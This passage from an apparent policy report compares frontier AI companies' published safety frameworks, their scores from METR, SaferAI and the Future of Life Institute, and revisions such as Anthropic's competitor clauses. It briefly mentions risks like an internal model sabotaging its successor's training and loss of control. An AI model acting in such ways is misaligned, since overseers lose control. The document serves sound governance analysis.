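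The laws also appear to have led few companies to adopt a framework for the first time. The only new framework since early 2025 has been DeepSeek's. By the time it appeared, New York had removed a clause on models trained on a stronger model's outputs, which CSIS thinks lawmakers had added because of DeepSeek. The companies that had frameworks when California's law took effect had written them voluntarily or to meet the Seoul deadline. So far, the laws have mainly kept existing frameworks in place and added to them. That could change as companies without frameworks grow large enough for the laws to cover them.

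Some companies still publish little even though the rules already cover them. Mistral, for example, can meet the EU code without publishing its whole framework. California requires a company to describe how it decides whether to deploy a model, but a short description may be enough until a court rules otherwise. The law may therefore not force xAI to connect its thresholds to its deployment decisions.

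In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it only to vetted organisations. This was the most notable act of restraint that year, and no framework law required it. The decision was consistent with Anthropic's Seoul promise, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it. New York had removed the clause that might have done so. Two months later, the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Those controls apply whether or not a company has a safety framework.

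## How much the published texts have in common

The twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 have similar outlines, but their commitments vary a lot in content and strength. METR looked for nine standard elements and found 82% of them across the twelve. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the same companies' frameworks for detail and firmness, and the median score was 18%. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, but neither is evidence of convergence because neither measures how the texts changed over time.

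### Ways to measure similarity

A checklist is the simplest method. A researcher lists elements that a framework might contain, such as capability thresholds or a schedule for tests, and records which of them each company includes. For any two companies *A* and *B*, the researcher can then calculate the overlap that Das and Guha used for government AI registers:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

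The overlap between two companies' texts is the number of elements they share divided by the number that either includes. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same elements). Checklists are quick and easy to repeat, but a vague sentence counts the same as three pages of detail.

Expert scoring deals with that problem by grading how specific and firm each promise is. But the results depend on the judges and the ideal they have in mind. An overall score is also a poor measure of similarity, since two companies can get the same total for quite different promises.

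Software can compare wording by splitting each text into short runs of words and counting the runs that two texts share. This works well for copied passages but badly for paraphrases. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", while OpenAI's for biological and chemical weapons concerns "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The two phrases describe much the same person but have no run of three words in common. Programs that compare meaning would detect the resemblance, but they might rate any two documents about AI and bioweapons as similar. Shared wording isn't always evidence that one company copied another, either. Several frameworks contain "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" (CBRN) because it is the standard phrase.

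### METR's nine elements

The table combines METR's results in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Elements, out of 9 | Overlap with Anthropic | SaferAI score | Risks covered, according to METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.00 | 34% | CBRN weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | 9 | 1.00 | 33% | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
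| G42 | 9 | 1.00 | 24% | Biological; offensive cybersecurity |
| Meta | 9 | 1.00 | 21% | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 1.00 | 20% | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Microsoft | 9 | 1.00 | 18% | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | 8 | 0.89 | 18% | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
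| Magic | 7 | 0.78 | 11% | Cyberattacks; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
| xAI | 6 | 0.67 | 16% | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Naver | 5 | 0.56 | 10% | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 0.56 | 16% | Cyberattacks; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | 4 | 0.44 | 8% | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs; insecure code |

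METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements and found 89 of a possible 108, or 82%. All twelve companies include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven include security for model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations each appear in nine frameworks. Eight companies include conditions for halting development, and seven say they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

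G42 matches Anthropic on all nine elements, so their overlap is 9/9, or 1.0. Naver has five: deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability and updates. Anthropic has those five and four more, so Naver and Anthropic have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56. NVIDIA also has five, but it shares only three of them with Naver. Seven elements appear in at least one of those two frameworks, so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. That is the lowest overlap among the 66 pairs, which average 0.72.

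These numbers depend heavily on the choice of elements. Almost any corporate policy would assign responsibility and mention updates. Without the three elements that every company has, the share of filled cells falls to 53 of 72 (74%). Anthropic's overlap with Naver drops to 0.33, and Naver's with NVIDIA to zero.

A coarser list makes the frameworks look more alike. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides a framework into three core areas: identifying and assessing risk, mitigating risk, and governance. If we sort METR's nine elements under those headings and count a heading as covered when a company has at least one element there, 34 of the 36 combinations of company and heading are covered, or 94%. The two gaps are in risk assessment at Cohere and NVIDIA, which both assess risks in other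 ways. The same data could therefore make the frameworks look 74%, 82% or 94% complete.

METR's list also favours the earliest adopters. An earlier version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described what three frameworks had in common, presumably those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three were therefore almost certain to score nine out of nine, while later companies scored according to how closely they resembled them. A useful practice that none of the three had would not have made the list. For the same reason, the lower average overlap among twelve companies is not evidence that the field has diverged since 2024.

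Guides like these may also make frameworks more alike. In November 2024, when only a handful of firms had published a framework, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* already described "an emerging consensus" about the core components. Buhl and her co-authors posted their guide on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit. That was probably too late to shape most of the frameworks published around the summit, but companies could have used it in later revisions.

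### What the same tick can mean

G42 and Anthropic have identical ticks but do not cover the same risks. G42 monitors for biological threats and cyberattacks. Anthropic also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that automate AI research. If chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons count as one risk, the two companies share two risks out of three, an overlap of 0.67. If each kind of weapon counts separately, they share two out of six, or 0.33.

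The differences across all twelve are wider:

- **Biological weapons and cyberattacks** are the common ground. Eleven companies list some form of each, but Cohere leaves out biological weapons and Naver's entry does not mention cyberattacks.
- **Automated AI research or self-improvement** appears at six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.
- **Loss of control** is a category of its own only at Naver and xAI, although Google DeepMind covers misalignment and Magic covers autonomous replication.
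- **Manipulation or persuasion** appears at Google DeepMind and NVIDIA.
- **Unlawful discrimination** appears at Cohere and NVIDIA, and **child sexual exploitation** only at Cohere.

Meta and G42 do not list the risk of a model acting on its own, the danger that most worries some researchers. Cohere considered that risk, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, and left them all out on the grounds that the studies were methodologically immature. But SaferAI found that most companies do not explain why they leave risks out.

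Companies that name the same risk may still disagree about how severe the harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. xAI's framework concerns misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The planned responses differ too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, while others only mention pausing its development. These are very different commitments, because a company can soon resume a paused project, but a checklist could count either as a commitment to halt development.

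### SaferAI's 65 criteria

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company got 10% for barely acknowledging a subject and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

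| Part of risk management | Lowest | Median | Highest | Composite of the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing the process | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **8% (Cohere)** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

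The composite is an imaginary company given the best score that any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. It shows how much room companies have to improve, and it is also a rough test of similarity. Its score would equal every real company's if all twelve texts were identical, or the top company's if one framework were best on every criterion. It scores 20 points more than Anthropic's framework, so different companies do best on different criteria.

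On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42 was the only company with a management committee dedicated to risk, which earned it 90%. OpenAI got 90% for its safety advisory group, and Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Amazon led on security measures with 74%, and NVIDIA scored highest for building attention to risk into engineers' daily work.

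The composite probably exaggerates the differences somewhat, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also includes the scorers' most generous mistakes. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easy to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The gap between the median and the composite is largest in governance, at 55 points, and smallest in risk analysis, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow board committees, risk officers and internal audit from banking or aviation but mostly have not, while good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If they are right, a lack of known methods excuses weak thresholds more than it excuses weak oversight.

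The frameworks also leave out some of the same things. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. None stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick a model into giving dangerous answers. The overlap formula doesn't count shared absences, so checklist comparisons like the one above miss this similarity.

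METR's nine elements also leave out competitor clauses, which give developers a way out of their commitments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index considered such clauses common to "all the developers". These clauses may be one of the more important things the leading frameworks share.

### Why 82% and 18% are compatible

The 82% is the share of cells in which METR found an element at all. The 18% is the median of twelve company scores, each a weighted average measured against an ideal that no company comes close to. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

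METR, for example, gives both Amazon and xAI a tick for addressing the security of model weights. SaferAI gives Amazon 74% for its security measures, because Amazon devotes nearly three pages to them and names particular encryption standards. It gives xAI zero, because xAI says only that it has implemented "appropriate information security standards". METR was right that both companies address the subject, but a customer or regulator could check far more of what Amazon wrote.

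METR and SaferAI also differ on evaluation schedules. METR found one at nine of the twelve companies, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve no more than 10% for how often they commit to testing. At least four of those seven must have a schedule by METR's standard, because only three companies lack one. METR accepts a promise to test before deployment, whereas SaferAI wanted a regular interval. SaferAI gave 100% to Anthropic, which specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power. It gave 90% to Naver for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, although Naver has only five of METR's nine elements.

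The two methods give more similar results on which companies are ahead. The six companies with all nine elements average 25% on SaferAI's scale, and the other six average 13%, though scores in the first group range from 18% for Microsoft to 34% for Anthropic. The results suggest that most companies use a common outline, that nearly all of them fill it with weak commitments, and that the weaknesses differ between companies. This roughly fits the idea that companies copied the outline to gain legitimacy, but it would also fit companies learning the outline from one another before anyone knew how to fill it in.

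### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has graded safety frameworks repeatedly, so its grades give a rough view of how the frameworks have changed. The table covers the five companies that have a framework and appear in all three of the most recent editions of the institute's index, starting with the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
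|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

On the institute's scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a D 1.0, the average for the five rose from about 1.6 to 1.9 in the second half of 2025 and then hardly moved. The gap between the best and worst grades grew from 0.7 to 1.0 to 1.7 points. If these frameworks were converging on one standard, we would expect that gap to shrink.

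This is weak evidence of divergence, because it covers only five companies and the widening comes mainly from Anthropic and xAI. The panel also gained a new member in 2026, and reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. Still, the grades provide no evidence that weaker companies are catching up with the leader.

The Future of Life Institute says it used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence but left the scoring to its own reviewers. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. The institute also reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The 8% to 34% range above comes from an earlier round, which assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the 2026 rewrite.

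The grades also depend on more than the published texts. In July 2026 reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams, although neither had published a framework. Anthropic's grade rose even though one reviewer thought its retreat from a unilateral pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A reviewer can reasonably find a framework both more detailed and less binding than its predecessor, and a single letter grade doesn't show this.

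### How far to trust the scorers

At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process should catch careless errors, but a reviewer who has already seen a colleague's score may be inclined to accept it. The process also doesn't show how often people scoring separately would agree. In the White House study, independent scorers initially differed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no judgements, and SaferAI's seven-point scale leaves more room for disagreement.

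Small differences between companies are therefore unreliable. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 of a point to the total, so three such changes could reverse the order of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Other rankings put Google ahead of Meta, including AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and conduct and gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The difference between Anthropic at 34% and Cohere at 8% is much more reliable. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, so critics can challenge individual judgements.

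SaferAI also disclosed a potential conflict of interest, since it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. The ranking may be deserved, because G42 promises annual external audits and few other companies promise anything comparable. But an adviser tends to recommend the practices it later rewards, so the high score may partly reflect how closely the framework follows SaferAI's own approach.

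The choice of benchmark probably affects the scores more than any individual judgement. The Cambridge-led Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 15 researchers score companies on the 42 practices in the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The top score was 82%, against 34% in SaferAI's study. The two studies looked at different documents, so their scores are not directly comparable, but part of the difference surely comes from the benchmarks. The British guide drew on ideas that AI companies were already developing, whereas SaferAI started from industries with decades of experience.

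The stricter standard is reasonable because regulators and investors may expect a company that warns of catastrophe to manage risk about as carefully as an airline. But AI developers lack the long accident records and well-understood components that aircraft makers have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models, and that science has produced no stable consensus about the new risks. It also warns that emerging practices at AI companies often conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. A low total score does not show whether a company ignored a sound practice or the practice does not transfer well to AI.

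Cohere's policy focuses on the everyday risks of selling AI to businesses, so it was bound to score low on a benchmark designed around catastrophic risks. It scored 8% overall, yet had the best score of the twelve for deciding which risks to prioritise. The low overall score is strong evidence that Cohere wrote a different kind of document, but weaker evidence that it manages its own risks badly.

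Finally, all of these methods depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. SaferAI gives credit for describing a process, even if the process is badly designed. A company could score well for having a threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also do more than it promises, or less, as the White House commitments and the missed deadlines showed.

### What a stronger test would need

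A test of convergence has to measure how similar the frameworks were at different dates. METR's table uses each company's latest text, so it compares Magic's 2024 policy with a Google framework from September 2025. A better study would calculate the average similarity between all the frameworks in force on each of a few fixed dates. It would track the same companies throughout, because a newcomer with an unusual policy could lower the average even if no other policy had changed.

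Researchers could then search those versions for reused text. They should first remove wording that comes from the Seoul commitments, the EU code or California's law, since companies may have taken it from the same official source. They should also measure how much of the shorter document appears in the longer one, because a brief policy copied from a long one would otherwise show little overlap. An unusual phrase that appears in one framework and later in another would be worth investigating, especially if an adviser or employee connects the two companies.

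The most informative step would be to classify each promise by who must do what, when, and with how much discretion. The table does this for four clauses about models that reach a dangerous level. METR quotes the first three, and SaferAI quotes the fourth, which is xAI's.

| Company | Who acts | What it does | When | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company | Does not deploy the model | The model reaches "High", until safeguards are in place | When it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks |
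| Amazon | The development team | Applies safeguards | Evaluations show that the model has crossed a critical threshold | Which safeguards are "appropriate" |
| Meta | The company | Stops development | It rates the risk critical and cannot mitigate it | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the threat |
| xAI | The company | May temporarily shut the system down | It considers the risks "material and unjustifiable" | Whether to act at all |

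METR credits all four companies with capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but the four have made different promises. Only Amazon's clause names the people who must act. Meta's goes furthest because it stops development, but it might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model, since Meta's model would then no longer "uniquely" enable the harm. xAI's clause permits a shutdown but doesn't require one.

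At least two people should code the clauses separately, without knowing which company wrote them, and publish how often their codes matched before they discussed any differences. Comparing texts from several dates would then show whether specific duties spread along with the headings, as expected from learning, or whether only the headings spread, as expected from copying for legitimacy.

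## Whether revisions strengthened or weakened the commitments

Companies have weakened their promises to stop work on dangerous models, but they now promise to tell outsiders more. This weakening is clearest in competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it has had such a clause since 2023 and has published nine versions of its policy.

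### From an emergency exception to a general condition

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example of such an emergency, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met that description.

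Version 2, in October 2024, set a much lower bar for reducing safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote. The first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with the same sentence.

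Anthropic dropped that sentence and the implied promise to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It also reversed the condition. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. Under version 2, Anthropic needed a reason to drop a safeguard, so doubt favoured keeping it. Under version 3, doubt favours going ahead. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, has three commitments related to competitors:

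| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
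| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | "Strong evidence" of this, and a comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. None of the three commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so.

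Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes these commitments in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

Anthropic had already loosened some rules before 2026. In version 2 of its policy, it dropped the sixfold safety buffer, stopped specifying its tests in advance, and extended the time limit between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter limit had led to rushed work and the science could not support a precise buffer. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* preferred an older promise to halt sales to new customers if a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown.

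In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its third-level security standard must cover, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards and had to comply.

### The same condition at other companies

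Three other leading companies had made at least some of their safeguards depend on rivals by April 2025, each in a different way.

| Date | Company | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless actor |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A rival passes a threshold without "equivalent" safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
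| February 2025 | Meta | Its thresholds cover only threats that its model would "uniquely enable" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It "cannot commit" to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally |

OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive of the three. Before lowering a safeguard, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Google set no comparable conditions. Meta does not need to announce anything, because its condition is part of the threshold.

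The idea of a competitor clause probably spread, but the wording did not. Anthropic was the first company to use one, and METR recommended something similar in its 2023 introduction to these policies. METR wanted any company using the exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that the company's scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's public acknowledgement comes fairly close to this. But the four companies' clauses share no arbitrary detail that would reveal copying, and a company worried about losing a race could easily have arrived at such an exception independently.

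The closest resemblance suggests that Google influenced Anthropic, even though Anthropic published the first framework. In February 2025 Google described some of its safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively". A year later, Anthropic separated its own plans from its "industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic did not credit Google and may have arrived at this structure independently.

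In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The history of competitor clauses supports only part of that finding. Anthropic removed an implied promise, and OpenAI added an exception to an existing one. Google had less to weaken, because its 2024 framework already allowed it to respond to a warning by refining its tests instead of pausing. Meta's first framework already contained its condition, so its promise was weak from the start. All three rivals adopted their clauses before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so they could not have been copying it.

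### What became stronger or wider

The main addition in version 3 is the regular risk report, in which Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

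Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Williams and Freund say no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They also note that regulators are supposed to receive broadly similar information under California's law and the EU code, so part of the improvement is that the public can read it too.

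Anthropic also made it harder to justify going ahead by pointing to competitors. If it concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board.

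Anthropic has to arrange an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but guarantees the full report to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

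The review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allowed an outsider to disagree publicly with the company on a central question, although readers could not see all of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had not concluded. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings.

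Revisions have added some risks to the frameworks and removed others. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite added sabotage by AI models but removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

Anthropic's non-binding goals have led to some real work. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had expressed only "moderate confidence" of success, so the target was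 probably not trivial.

OpenAI strengthened its process in November 2026 by introducing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes could test Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards, since Anthropic would have to decide whether OpenAI's reviews are a significant improvement on its own and what adopting them would cost.

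### Whether the old promises could have worked

Critics argue that companies are lowering the standard together. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a rival lacks it, a third company can cite both. OpenAI's promise to keep its protection above the rival's only partly prevents this, because if the rival's protection falls far, OpenAI can lower its own to just above it. Critics also object that a company has not bound itself if it can rewrite its promise whenever the promise becomes hard to keep. According to Williams and Freund, some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe its commitment to pause was binding.

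Anthropic replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that the old policy was heading towards requirements that no company could meet in time. Many people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves at the higher levels. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal and wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of one.

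He also argues that honest assessment is harder if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, because everyone involved then has a reason to find that it has not. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The incentive could have influenced such a subjective decision, though this does not prove that it did.

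The honesty argument is a good reason to change who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the obligation to pause, because a company can be more honest about crossing a threshold partly because crossing it matters less. An independent body could make the decision while the obligation stayed in place. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge such questions for all the leading developers, but no such body had that authority when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

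Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and thought it better to admit this. But they wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals.

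### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

One way to meet the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall, so a year at twice the normal rate would bring an 81-fold gain. METR calculated that the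 private figures in the August report implied a rate of 1.97 times normal, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against a sceptic's possible suspicion that it had made the threshold harder to meet just as it approached it. The declaration also fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier once declaring the threshold met no longer implied a pause. Anthropic also had legal reasons to be candid with investors, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

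The declaration committed Anthropic to security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but not to a pause. It is unclear whether the competitor commitments now apply. They concern individual highly capable models, and Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for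 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is good evidence that a company can drop a promise to pause and still pause. It is weaker evidence that the policy works, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as voluntary and the company can end it at any time. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already argued that companies need to stop, not slow down, mocks its length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could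 not build AI safely.

Rivals' actions since Anthropic's rewrite only partly support Williams and Freund's fear that others would use it to weaken their own promises. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 2026). Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, then, its closest competitor was still willing to stop, at least temporarily. OpenAI's new safety cases also suggest that it did not treat the rewrite as permission to do less. DeepSeek's December policy is more worrying because its moving baselines already make its ordinary rules depend on rivals, which reduces the need for a separate competitor clause.

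## Evaluators, advisers and staff who work with several companies

A shared adviser can give several companies the same idea without any of them copying another. This may have happened with the competitor clauses of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The companies worded them differently, but METR had recommended such an exception in 2023, before any of Anthropic's rivals had one. A person or organisation that takes a policy template from one adopter to another is called a carrier, and METR was the main carrier of safety frameworks. It helped shape the first policies of Anthropic and G42, and it probably supplied the basic design that most companies share. There is much less evidence that METR or anyone else supplied the wording.

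### The design METR proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. It recommended five components and offered sample language for each. They correspond closely to the nine elements that METR later looked for in published frameworks:

| Component METR recommended in 2023 | Elements METR later looked for |
|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue | Capability thresholds |
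| Protections: what the company needs to contain the risk | Security for model weights; safeguards on deployment |
| Evaluation: how to catch early warning signs | Full elicitation; a schedule for evaluations |
| Response: pausing if protections fall behind | Conditions for halting deployment; conditions for halting development |
| Accountability: outside checks and orderly changes | Accountability; a procedure for updates |

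To some extent, companies probably followed METR's design, and METR probably read their frameworks with that design in mind.

The choice of capability thresholds is better evidence of a common origin, because companies could have built their frameworks around the severity and likelihood of harm instead. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five leading frameworks with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000, and found that the frameworks often leave unclear how a test result relates to severity and likelihood, which established risk management treats as basic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon surely employ people who know those standards, so if each company had started from scratch, we might expect at least one to have taken that approach. Instead, most started from what a model can do, as METR had proposed.

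This fits normative isomorphism, in which shared professional norms make organizations more alike. But the older standards predate general-purpose AI, so companies also had a practical reason to look elsewhere.

Anthropic thanked METR for "substantial advice and collaboration" and described its 2023 policy as being in the spirit of a framework that METR and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were developing. Their most specific contribution was to the tests for autonomous replication, on which Anthropic consulted them both. A model would count as showing early signs of this ability if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks overall. In its announcement, Anthropic called METR's expertise "instrumental" in designing its evaluations.

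### Templates and their traces
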